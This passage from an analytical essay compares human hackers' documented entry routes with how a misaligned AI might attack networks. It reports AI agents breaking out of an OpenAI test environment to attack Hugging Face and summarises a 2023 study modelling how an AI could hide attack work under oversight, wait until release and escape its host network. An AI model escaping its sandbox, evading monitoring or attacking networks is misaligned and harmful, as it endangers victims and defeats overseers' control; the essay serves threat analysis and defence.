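# What Human Hackers' Choices Can and Cannot Tell Us About How an AI Would Attack Networks

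## Routes into networks and what attackers' choices reveal

To steal from an organisation's computers, spy on them or shut them down, an attacker first has to get into its network. Security companies have investigated enough break-ins to know which routes people use most. Some of these attackers are criminals. Others belong to state hacking groups, which work for a government or under its direction and which analysts often call advanced persistent threats (APTs). The published investigations of both make up the human record, which companies use to decide what to defend first.

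The record may also bear on how a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would attack networks. Such an AI might take the same routes as people, for the same reasons. But it could also choose differently, because copies of it might work in parallel for little money, nobody could send it to prison, and it might pursue a goal that neither a thief nor a spy has.

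People already commonly use AI to hack, but this differs from a misaligned AI attacking on its own. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarizes the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, reports that the median attacker in its data on generative AI sought help with 15 documented attack techniques. In those cases, a person wanted the break-in and the AI assisted. A misaligned AI would pursue its own goal and choose the victims, the route and when to stop.

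### The main routes

A route is the way an attacker first gets into a network. Attackers who enter by the same route can then do very different things, such as copying files, taking over more machines, or encrypting everything and demanding a ransom. Four routes matter most for comparing people with AI.

An attacker with stolen credentials can log in as a real user. Many of the passwords come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes how brokers package and resell these logins, so that a ransomware gang can buy access to a company and spend its effort on the rest of the attack.

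Direct exploitation means breaking in through a flaw in a system that the organisation itself runs. Between June and October 2025, the security company ReliaQuest investigated attacks by Akira, a ransomware group. Akira got into large companies through remote-access devices that those companies had acquired when they bought smaller firms. The devices had unpatched flaws, meaning that the manufacturer had issued a fix, or patch, but the owner had not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before any patch exists.

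Attackers who deceive staff rely on a person rather than a software flaw. In one case ReliaQuest investigated, the criminal group Scattered Spider impersonated a company's chief financial officer to the IT help desk and passed the identity check using a date of birth and fragments of a social security number collected beforehand. Deception often gives the attacker a valid login, so it overlaps with the first route, and analysts do not all separate the two in the same way.

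The fourth route is supply-chain compromise, in which attackers tamper with a supplier's software, hardware or service to reach its customers. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that began with Drift, an application from the company Salesloft that customers had connected to their accounts at Salesforce, a large provider of customer databases. The attackers stole the digital tokens that gave Drift access to those accounts and used them to copy the customers' data. The victims included Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler.

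Attackers can also reach many organisations at once by exploiting a flaw in software they all run. In August 2025 a group that investigators link to FIN11, a long-running extortion gang, began exploiting a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage finances and operations, apparently before Oracle had a patch. The extortion emails followed in September, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business. Each victim ran its own copy of the program, so this was direct exploitation, but the same flaw gave the attackers access to all of them. The term "one-to-many route" covers both this kind of attack and supply-chain compromise.

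### How often attackers use each route

Mandiant and Verizon publish the two most widely used sets of figures. Mandiant draws on its own casework, which included more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025. Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches that took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025.

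| Route | Mandiant, share of investigations with a known route | Verizon, share of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exploitation | 32% | 31% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 13% |
| Deception of staff | 11% voice phishing, 6% email phishing | 16% phishing, 6% pretexting |
| Supply-chain compromise | 5% third-party compromise; tampered software falls under "other" | No comparable share; 48% of breaches have some third-party involvement |
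| Remaining categories | 10% prior compromise, 8% web compromise, 6% insiders, 13% other | – |

Phishing is a fraudulent message that gets someone to hand over a password or open a malicious file. In pretexting, the attacker builds a false relationship with the victim, often over the phone. Prior compromise means that one group broke in and a second took over its foothold. Web compromise covers booby-trapped websites and advertisements. Verizon's shares exclude breaches that came from employees' mistakes or misuse, and Verizon counts a case as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data got out.

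The two companies now agree closely on direct exploitation, but for several years they differed on which route human attackers used most. Exploitation has ranked first in Mandiant's cases for six years running, while credential abuse ranked first in Verizon's until this edition.

Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in Verizon's figures, but TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* attributes some of the drop to the addition of pretexting as a separate entry route. The rise in exploitation from 20% to 31% looks more substantial. Help Net Security attributes it to slow patching, reporting that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

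The figures for suppliers are much further apart, mostly because the companies count different things. Mandiant's 5% covers cases in which an attacker got into one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and used that foothold to reach others. Mandiant puts tampering with software before it reaches the customer under "other", alongside password guessing and several unrelated techniques. An appendix that sorts Mandiant's findings by MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, lists supply-chain compromise at 1.7%, with 1.5 points for software and 0.2 for hardware. That catalogue divides attacks up differently, so the 1.7% cannot simply be added to the 5%. But even if everything under "other" were supply-chain compromise, the total would be 18%, well short of the 32% for direct exploitation.

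Verizon's 48% is far broader. According to TechTarget, it counts three kinds of case: a vendor's product was part of the way in (as in the 2020 SolarWinds attack), a vendor held the victim's data, or a vendor had a connection into the victim's network. The first kind includes ordinary flaws in products that the victim bought and ran. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that Alex Pinto, who leads the research at Verizon, said of the previous edition that the count includes software vulnerabilities because a company's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable. A firm that never patched its own remote-access device can therefore appear in both the 31% and the 48%. This makes the 48% a much better measure of dependence on vendors than of how often attackers choose to go through one.

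Both companies also count break-ins rather than attackers' decisions, which are better evidence of their preferences. A single decision to attack Drift produced many victims, as did a single decision to exploit the Oracle flaw, so both would count for less if the companies counted decisions. Both datasets cover only break-ins that somebody noticed and reported, and both end before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research in 2026.

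### Five patterns in the human record

Analysts who want to predict an AI attacker from human ones would probably start from five regularities:

1. Credentials and known flaws come before novel methods.
2. Supplier compromise is rarer than direct entry, in which the attacker gets into each target separately.
3. State groups spread an implant (a hidden program that lets them return) widely but follow up on few victims.
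4. Attackers reuse methods that work.
5. State espionage groups stay quiet for long periods.

The evidence for the first comes partly from the war in Ukraine. Volodymyr Styran and Denys Yashchuk reviewed 46 incident reports on Russian operations from CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, and noted whether the use of a software exploit was confirmed in each phase of each attack. Styran's *Exploits Were Never the Point* (published as arunninghacker, 2026) reports that 58% of initial access involved no exploit and 35% of the operations succeeded without one at any stage. The two also asked 25 professional penetration testers, who break into networks with permission, how often exploits figure in their work. The testers correctly indicated that exploits are concentrated at the point of entry, but overestimated the rate by 14 to 55 percentage points. Styran acknowledges that one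 war is a narrow sample, but attackers who are already inside a network seem to behave the same way elsewhere. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites a Verizon finding that 83% of incidents in which attackers gained higher privileges involved no exploited vulnerability.

The claim about known flaws is less certain. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were all zero-days. *M-Trends 2026*, Google's summary of Mandiant's report (Kutscher, 2026), puts the average time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, so exploitation now tends to begin about a week before the patch comes out. The evidence still supports a weaker version of the pattern, in which a few groups find new flaws and others follow. Mandiant's history of a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, fits this version. At least four groups probably used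 the flaw before SAP issued a patch in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards, when it was public knowledge and they needed only a victim who had been slow to patch.

The second pattern holds by a wide margin in Mandiant's figures. ReliaQuest lists supply-chain compromise among the five most common entry techniques in its customers' incidents, but this can be consistent with the pattern, since a technique can be in the top five and still be far less common than the first. A better reason for caution is that the totals mix different kinds of attacker. Of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, 41% were after money and 16% were engaged in espionage. Mandiant names several espionage groups that went through service providers to steal from the providers' customers. One of them, UNC5221, broke into a software provider and used that access to reach a legal organisation and a government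 body in the United States. Supplier compromise may therefore be much more common among spies than it is overall.

SolarWinds is the best-known case of the third pattern, a wide spread with a narrow follow-up. The 2025 evidence for it is only partial, because Mandiant observed the two halves in separate operations. After exploiting the SAP flaw, attackers, including suspected Chinese espionage groups, installed backdoors, looked around and, as far as Mandiant could see, did nothing more. In other cases, Chinese espionage groups took only material about particular people or subjects.

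Reuse is easier to document. Mandiant attributes the Oracle campaign to FIN11 partly because it matched the group's earlier pattern of finding a zero-day in a widely used business program, stealing from many victims at once, and sending branded extortion demands weeks later. Some of the malware was a rewritten version of a tool from a similar campaign in late 2024. According to ReliaQuest, the top entry techniques in its customers' incidents have hardly changed since 2023. But attackers do drop methods that stop working. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's investigations in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and Cobalt Strike's BEACON, a once ubiquitous attack tool, fell from 28% in 2021 to 2%.

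The fifth pattern has the clearest numbers. Dwell time is the number of days an attacker spends in a network before anyone detects the intrusion. The median was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage. Kutscher reports dwell times of nearly 400 days with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that espionage groups install on network equipment too simple to run security software. Criminals mostly spend less time in a network than spies do. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to collect a ransom, and the median was seven days in cases where the victim learned of the attack from the attacker.

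### What a choice reveals

All five patterns describe what attackers did, but to predict what a different kind of attacker would do, we need to know why these attackers did it. Economists have worked on a version of that problem since the 1930s.

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson published *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could measure. Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have bought basket B for no more money, her choice ranks A above B. Samuelson then required consistency, meaning that if she buys B on another day, it must be because A had become too expensive for what she was spending. In symbols, if she buys A at prices p, and p·B ≤ p·A, then whenever she buys B at other prices q, q·A > q·B, where the dot means the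 total cost of the basket at those prices. Samuelson later named the approach revealed preference.

The inference works because the economist knows the prices and knows that the shopper could have bought basket B. Without that knowledge, the same purchase reveals much less. Someone who walks in the rain without an umbrella may enjoy getting wet, but she may also have expected sunshine, found the umbrella too heavy to carry, or not own one. Her behaviour reflects her values, her beliefs, the effort involved and the options she had, and a single observation cannot separate them. When several explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, we cannot tell from the behaviour which one is true. Economists call this an identification problem.

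Nobody outside a hacking group knows what an operation cost, which other ways in the group considered, or what it thought its chances were. Sometimes outsiders can't even tell the group's goal from how it got in. In 2025 several groups exploited the same flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. One of them, UNC6349, which Mandiant suspects was a Chinese espionage team, concentrated on reconnaissance and establishing a foothold. Another, UNC6357, wanted money and used the flaw to install ransomware. Both groups got in the same way, and only their later behaviour showed that their goals differed.

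### A simple model of the choice

A small model helps to keep the possible explanations separate. Suppose an attacker compares routes by expected payoff:

payoff = (chance of success × value of the organisations reached) − cost − (chance of detection × detection loss)

Detection loss is what the attacker expects to lose if discovered. For a criminal this could be prison, for a spy agency a diplomatic dispute or tools that no longer work once defenders have studied them, and for an AI shutdown. Practitioners already reason in roughly these terms. Styran's list of situations in which an exploit is the wrong tool includes those where the risk of detection outweighs the value of the access, where a zero-day is worth saving for later, and where an easier path exists.

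These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured real ones. An espionage group wants to get into five organisations, each worth 100 to it, and would lose 100 if detected. It can enter each organisation directly or compromise one supplier that serves all five.

| | Direct entry, per organisation | Direct entry, all five | Through the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × value | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 300 | 0.4 × 500 = 200 |
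| Cost | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Chance of detection × detection loss | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 50 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Payoff | 40 | 200 | 20 |

Direct entry is worth 200 and the supplier route 20, so the group chooses direct entry. This calculation treats the five direct break-ins as independent, although one alert defender may warn the others. It also assumes that the group cares only about the average outcome, not the spread of outcomes.

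In this example, the group goes direct because the supplier attack is less likely to succeed and costs more, and each of these disadvantages lowers the supplier's payoff by 100 points. An observer who saw the choice without knowing these numbers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the group avoided the supplier because the risk of detection there was three times as high. The supplier attack runs that risk only once, so its expected detection loss is 30, against 50 for the five direct entries. If the supplier attack were as likely to succeed as a direct entry, or if it cost only 50, its payoff would rise to 120, still below the 200 from going direct. With both changes, its payoff would be 220, and the supplier would be the better choice.

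The observer must also consider very different groups that would have done the same thing. Each group below differs from the base case in one respect.

| Invented group | Direct entry | Through the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 200 | 20 |
| Does not mind detection at all (detection loss of 0) | 250 | 50 |
| Wants only one of the five organisations | 40 | −140 |
| Believes the supplier attack has a 0.2 chance of success | 200 | −80 |
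| Can carry out the supplier attack for 50 | 200 | 120 |
| Has no supplier within reach | 200 | no such option |

All six groups go direct. The fearless and base-case groups have different values, the pessimistic group has different beliefs, and the last two differ in costs and in options, but each would appear in the human record as one more direct entry. An observer learns only that the group's detection loss is below 500, because with the other numbers held fixed, the group goes direct for any loss from zero up to 500, and beyond that neither attack is worth making.

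More observations help if one term changes between them and the rest stay the same, because the attackers' response then gives evidence about that term. For example, Kutscher links the decline of email phishing to better automated filters, which lowered its chance of success. Attackers moved to phone calls, which filters cannot easily stop, and this suggests that they respond to the chance of success. But real attackers rarely face a change in only one term, and a second may have changed here too. ReliaQuest thinks AI has probably reduced the effort of writing a convincing story in any language, and so the effort of deception.

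A pattern among human hackers transfers to an AI attacker if the reasons behind it would also hold for the AI, so the choice of explanation matters a great deal. If state groups mostly leave suppliers alone because such operations take months of skilled work, an AI that can do plenty of that work might behave differently. If the groups hold back because they fear exposure, the prediction depends on how much an AI stands to lose from discovery. If they only wanted a few particular victims, it depends on whether the AI also wants only a few.

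## The case for using human attackers as a guide

Human attackers' choices depend partly on weaknesses in their victims' networks, which would be there for any attacker. If a company leaves a known flaw unpatched on a remote-access device, a ransomware gang, a spy agency and an AI can all get in through it. Analysts who favor using the human record as a guide argue that such weaknesses determine most choices of route, since even an AI with unusual goals would find the same passwords and unpatched devices.

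They also argue that AI models' methods should resemble human attackers' because the models learned to hack largely from what people have written about hacking.

### What the target decides

Attackers use stolen credentials far more often than the figures for first entry suggest. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share for first entry and more than any other entry technique it tracks.

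Part of the reason is that leaked logins keep working for a long time. Security Management reports that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with passwords and keys leaked on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Verizon found that half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts were still open after almost eight months. In a separate set of cloud data, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Help Net Security reports that half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had suffered the leak within 95 days of the attack. This timing is consistent with attackers using the leaked logins, but doesn't prove that they did.

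If a login works for three months, any attacker who finds it in that time can use it, whether human or AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used third parties' publicly exposed credentials to further the attack. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar concludes that a valid stolen login is as useful a shortcut for an AI as for a person.

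Slow patching has a similar effect. Verizon used more than a billion records to measure how long flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities stayed open. After a week, 60–70% were still open, a share that barely changed over four years, however experienced the organisation was. After four weeks, 35% were open in 2025, up from 27% the year before. Volume seems to be the main cause, since the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Verizon suggests that the first-week figure may be close to a practical limit on how fast organisations can patch. If so, an AI attacker will have the same few weeks as a human one to exploit these flaws.

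Many of the open flaws are also old. Verizon examined 991 flaws on the list that had shown some exploitation activity over the past 12 months. Nearly half showed activity almost every day, and 80% of that group had entered the public register of vulnerabilities before 2024. Verizon counted activity rather than successful break-ins, and some of it may be automated probing that finds nothing, but attackers would be unlikely to keep it up for years if it never worked.

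The evidence on how software is concentrated in a few suppliers is less direct. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's internet scans found between 45,000 and 50,000 wireless modems that exposed the same management page to the internet, all too old for the manufacturer to support. Some had default passwords, and others had flaws that nobody would now patch. Any attacker who learns to get past that page has tens of thousands of devices to choose from. Concentration therefore makes one-to-many routes more attractive to any attacker, human or AI, who wants many victims.

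Code review, in which programmers check one another's changes before release, affects how many flaws reach customers and how easily someone can slip in a malicious change. Reviewers miss many flaws. In Verizon's data, 89% of organisations had to patch memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program handles its memory. Attackers have had a public guide to exploiting these flaws since 1996. Even companies with mature development processes took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in the three most common categories.

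According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, AI tools now generate more reports of flaws than people can sort through, and the backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including that of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Sorting reports of accidental flaws is a different job from spotting deliberate ones, but both take up the time of people who can read code well, so malicious changes may be getting easier to hide.

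The last target-side cause, the time updates take to reach customers, helps the defender. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian state hackers tampered with the system the company used to build updates for Orion, its network-management program. They were testing their code in October 2019, and customers downloaded the infected updates the following spring. An attacker who takes this route has to wait for the supplier to release an update and for customers to install it, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. If customers installed an infected update at the rate they fix known exploited flaws, about a third of systems would still not have it after four weeks. This delay is one reason supplier compromise is rare, and it would apply to an AI as well. But it only affects attacks that rely on tampered software, and the attackers who stole Drift's access tokens did not need anyone to install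 anything.

### Learning to hack from people

A language model learns from text that includes incident reports, security courses and the code of hacking tools. When it has to break into something, the methods it knows best will be the ones people have described most often. It may also download and use the same tools, since many are free.

The way human hackers use AI seems to support this. Verizon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against. The median technique they sought AI help with already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware or hacking tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed were rare (used by at most one known tool). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports Anthropic's own analysis of 832 banned accounts. The analysis recorded 13,873 malicious actions, and every one fitted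 a category in the ATT&CK catalogue. The user with the highest risk score, an espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, had connected Claude to open-source tools that penetration testers use.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two analyses draw on largely the same accounts, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. People chose most of the techniques and asked the AI to help, so the techniques reflect the people's preferences more than the AI's. The perfect fit with the catalogue is also less impressive because the researchers used the catalogue to sort the actions. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it has no entry for letting an AI link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next, which is what set the espionage group apart.

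Developers also train models by rewarding success at tasks. A model trained this way can find methods that no person wrote down, but what it learns depends on what the training rewards. McKerchar points out that there is no public collection of writing on how to stay hidden in a network, and that training on coding tasks does not reward a model for avoiding detection. The argument from training therefore supports some of the five patterns much better than others. It gives good reason to expect an AI to use stolen logins and reuse published methods, but hardly any reason to expect it to be as patient as a state espionage group.

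The July 2026 intrusion is a better test, because AI agents chose the steps themselves. Several security specialists thought those steps looked ordinary. McKerchar writes that the techniques "were not novel". Elastic, which sells intrusion-detection software, says "The path was familiar" and matches each stage to detection rules it already offered. Outpost24's *OpenAI Hugging Face Breach* finds that no single behaviour was entirely new, and that the novelty was the agents' ability to combine behaviours at scale without human help.

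All three companies sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to reassure customers that the products they own still work. Hugging Face's judgement that the weaknesses were well understood, as reported by Outpost24, counts for more, because a victim usually has reason to make an attack sound exotic. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the attack "very sophisticated". The two judgements can both be true, because a skilled attacker can do remarkable things with known techniques.

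Although the agents used familiar techniques, Elastic lists behaviour that would have looked odd in a careful human operator. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed strong technical moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. A defender could use records of human attacks to guess which techniques the agents would try and still be surprised by how the agents carried them out.

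### An early attempt: the ERA study of 2023

The idea of using human attackers as a guide predates the evidence from real AI agents. In 2023 a researcher on the ERA Fellowship research programme proposed state hacking groups as the reference class, or set of past cases, for predicting attacks by advanced AI. People who warned of catastrophe from misaligned AI often mentioned large cyberattacks but rarely said how one would unfold. State groups had carried out the largest attacks on record, and investigators had described those attacks in detail. The researcher reasoned that an AI with roughly human abilities would, like these groups, have to study the target, write malware, acquire computers to attack from, get into the network and move around it.

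The researcher next estimated how much work this takes. After SolarWinds, technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had been involved in the attack. The executives had a reason to exaggerate because the attackers had breached their companies, so the researcher assumed 200 engineers instead. If each worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks, the total is 64,000 hours. One estimate for the sabotage malware Stuxnet was ten engineers for two to three years, or 40,000 to 60,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. APT1, a Chinese state group, had about 1,000 servers, and the researcher guessed that assembling a network of that size would take at least 10,000 hours. Based on these figures, the researcher set the lower bound for one operation at 10,000 hours of skilled human work.

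To turn work into time, the study used a short formula:

time = workload / (number of agents × speed × share of actions devoted to the attack)

Speed is relative to a human. The last term stands for human oversight. If people are watching an AI, it has to spend most of its effort on its assigned job and can spend only a small share on the attack. The researcher thought a share of 0.1 would be too high, because the AI's output would fall by about a tenth and somebody would notice.

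In the study's central example, 100 agents work at five times human speed and devote one action in a hundred to the attack. Multiplying 100 × 5 × 0.01 gives 5, so the group gets through five hours of human work every hour. At that rate 10,000 hours of work takes 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The other terms matter just as much:

| Situation | Agents | Speed | Share | Time for 10,000 hours of work |
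|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 200,000 hours (about 23 years) |
| Central example | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours (about 83 days) |
| "Strong superintelligence" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) |
| Central example without oversight | 100 | 5 | 1 | 20 hours |

The last row is not in the study but follows from its formula, and it explains why the researcher worried so much about an AI escaping its developers' network. (The study also lists ten agents at ten times human speed with a share of 0.01 as needing 100 hours. By its own formula they would need 10,000.)

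The researcher concluded that an attack on this scale was unrealistic during training and would take hundreds of days during outside evaluation. An AI that understood its situation would do best to wait until it had been released to customers, which left defenders time to notice its preparations. An AI that could only work on an attack in short bursts would need to store and retrieve its findings about 200 times for 1,000 hours of research, so the researcher recommended monitoring its long-term memory. The researcher also recommended watching for an AI acquiring large numbers of computers.

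The formula is simple enough to be useful, but it assumes that doubling the agents always halves the time. Some steps can't begin until others end, and a customer's update schedule doesn't depend on the number of agents. The 10,000 hours are not a firm lower bound. In a discussion of the study, the researcher accepted that an exceptional human team might need only hundreds or thousands of hours, though hundreds seemed implausible.

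Three years later, events have tested several of the assumptions:

- **Evaluation would slow an attack down.** It did not in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were undergoing an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, and Elastic puts their roughly 17,600 actions there within about five days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents' assigned task was hacking, however, so they did not have to hide it behind 99 innocent actions. In the study's terms, the share was far above 0.01.
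- **The AI would stay on its host network.** The researcher called this a critical assumption and doubted it even then. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet and, according to Elastic, took over another company's code-testing environment and attacked from there. This falls short of what the study meant by escape, which was an AI running a copy of itself on outside machines.
- **The attacker would need a large network of its own.** The agents sent their commands through ordinary public services and used many short-lived computing environments. In this case at least, the work of building a network like APT1's largely disappeared.
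- **Only an AI with broadly human abilities could run such an operation.** The espionage group of November 2025 already had Claude carry out reconnaissance, exploitation, movement through networks and theft of data, although people had built the system around it and set its aims.

Neither case tests the 10,000-hour figure, because a count of an AI's actions doesn't convert into hours of skilled human work. The study's general approach holds up better than its schedule, because the agents went through most of the stages that human attackers do, but oversight held them back for much less time than the researcher expected.

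### Same costs, different goals

Even if every target-side cause holds, a shared target determines only the effort and expense of each route and its chance of success. The best route also depends on what the attacker wants and how much it stands to lose if noticed, so it could differ for two attackers facing the same passwords and patches. A thief may be satisfied with any company that can pay, while an AI might need access to one particular laboratory, or to thousands of organisations at once.

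Those who favour the human record can answer that the time and money each method takes often determine the choice, even when attackers' goals differ. If an attacker can either buy a working login or spend weeks looking for a new flaw, the login is the better choice for almost any goal that requires being inside the network. A different goal would change that choice only if the login were not enough to achieve it. In the invented example from the first section, even a group with no fear of detection chose direct entry.

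AI could make every attack method easier without changing which ones are easiest. Styran, writing as arunninghacker, argues that repetitive work is the easiest to automate, and that writing lures and harvesting passwords is more repetitive than exploiting unusual flaws. Generative AI would then scale up the ordinary methods at least as fast as the exotic ones. This is a practitioner's argument rather than a measurement, and it concerns AI used by humans.

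The reply works less well where the effort needed to exploit the same weakness depends on who is attacking. Verizon found that the chance of attackers returning to a flaw drops by about half once they have left it alone for 30 days, and keeps falling after that. Verizon connects this to the limited number of exploits attackers can develop and maintain at a time, and warns that generative AI could upend the pattern.

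Goals also determine which targets matter, but the figures on passwords and patches describe typical organisations. An attacker who can choose among thousands of companies will find one with a leaked password, but a specific, well-protected network may not have one. The ERA researcher expected the most valuable targets, such as nuclear command systems, to have closed the well-known routes already, so an AI might have to invent new ones.

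Human attackers use credentials and known flaws before novel methods (pattern 1), and this is a fairly good guide to how an AI would attack an ordinary organisation. The case is stronger for credentials, because a valid login takes little effort to get, works at once and stays useful however skilled the attacker is at other things. Human attackers already exploit flaws an average of about a week before the patch, according to Mandiant, and an AI that could easily find new flaws would have even less reason to wait for published ones. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and other people's exposed credentials to further the attack. The pattern is a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended target, because careful defenders deal with stolen passwords and old flaws first.

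## The case for discounting the human record

Even if every attacker faces the same passwords and unpatched devices, people's past choices could be a poor guide to an AI's. Attackers' circumstances may change, human attackers may have made mistakes, and the record leaves out attacks that nobody found. Different evidence bears on each of these problems.

### When circumstances change

In the 1960s economists used regularities in past data to advise governments. One was that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting higher inflation. The American economist Robert Lucas explained the flaw in this reasoning in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). A firm that sees the price of its product rise has to guess whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. If prices have usually been stable,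 the firm will attribute much of the rise to demand and hire more workers. But if the government keeps inflation high on purpose, firms learn to expect it and stop hiring in response. The old regularity disappears even though the firms' goals haven't changed.

Lucas's remedy was to measure what underlies people's behavior, such as their tastes and the technology they work with, which should stay much the same when policy changes. An economist who can measure those can work out what people will do under a new policy.

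Human attackers' habits are regularities of this kind. An AI could differ from people in the resources an attack takes, how much it loses if detected, and its goals, all at the same time. This makes the problem harder than the one Lucas described, in which the same firms faced a new policy.

An analyst could predict that an AI will enter directly because people do. Or she could keep only the measured conditions, such as how long a leaked password works, and recalculate what an attacker with different goals would choose. Lucas's critique is an objection to the first method and a reason to use the second.

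The two methods can give opposite answers. In the invented example from the first section, direct entry into five organisations was worth 200 to an espionage group, and the supplier route was worth 20. An AI could face the same costs, risks and chances of success but have a plan that works only if it gets into all five. Access to all five would still be worth 500, but access to four would be worth nothing. The chance that five separate break-ins all succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078.

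| Attacker | Direct entry, all five | Through the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Values each organisation separately | 200 | 20 |
| Needs all five | 0.078 × 500 − 50 − 50 ≈ −61 | 0.4 × 500 − 150 − 30 = 20 |

Copying the group's choice predicts direct entry, while recalculating it predicts the supplier. (The result assumes that the break-ins are independent and that the AI gets one try at each. It could easily change if the AI could keep trying.)

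Recalculation is hard because outsiders rarely know most of the numbers. Targets can also change. If companies expected AI attackers, they might patch faster or cancel leaked passwords sooner, and older measurements of their weaknesses would be misleading too.

Lucas showed only that a regularity can fail under new conditions. Human attackers largely moved from email to the telephone when email filters improved, but stolen logins would probably appeal even to a very different attacker.

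### When attackers make mistakes

The argument so far assumes that human attackers choose sensibly, given their aims. If they make predictable mistakes, which psychologists call cognitive biases, an AI without those biases might choose differently even with the same aims and costs.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on red teamers, professionals who attack networks with the owner's permission. The largest, *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), had more than 130 of them (132 in the first report, 138 or 139 in later papers) attack a simulated company network over two days, each working alone. The network had 50 real machines. Some participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but were impossible to break into. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, that there might be deception on the network,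 which made four groups.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed data from 123 participants. Participants given neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits, compared with 1.9 for those given both. When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address targeted a decoy.

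A perfectly rational attacker or an AI would also waste effort on decoys that look real, so these losses alone are not evidence of bias. The evidence for bias is in how people reacted. Participants with decoys but no warning produced 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, a well-known exploit, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. That would be confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes.

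Participants who knew there might be deception targeted twice as many decoys as those who didn't, and one of them reported wasting a lot of time looking for the deception. The researchers connect this with the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a plan because of the effort they have already put in. The participants could also have reasonably guessed that finding the deception was part of the job.

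Other researchers have also looked for biases after the event. Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate (2019), in *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?*, studied a small group of red teamers who thought aloud as they worked, and found confirmation bias and anchoring, in which a first impression has too much influence on later judgments. Gutzwiller and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers*, reanalysed the Tularosa data with a new measure of bias. This exploratory study reported confirmation bias and framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether options are presented as gains or losses.

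IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, then funded ReSCIND, a programme in which researchers tried to provoke biases. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 61 participants in three rounds. Each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated small business with 38 machines, 13 of them on the only complete path to the most valuable data. In two of the rounds the researchers planted lures, described in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025). One was a file of password notes that offered faster access at a higher risk of detection. Another was a set of ordinary accounts whose names suggested administrator powers.

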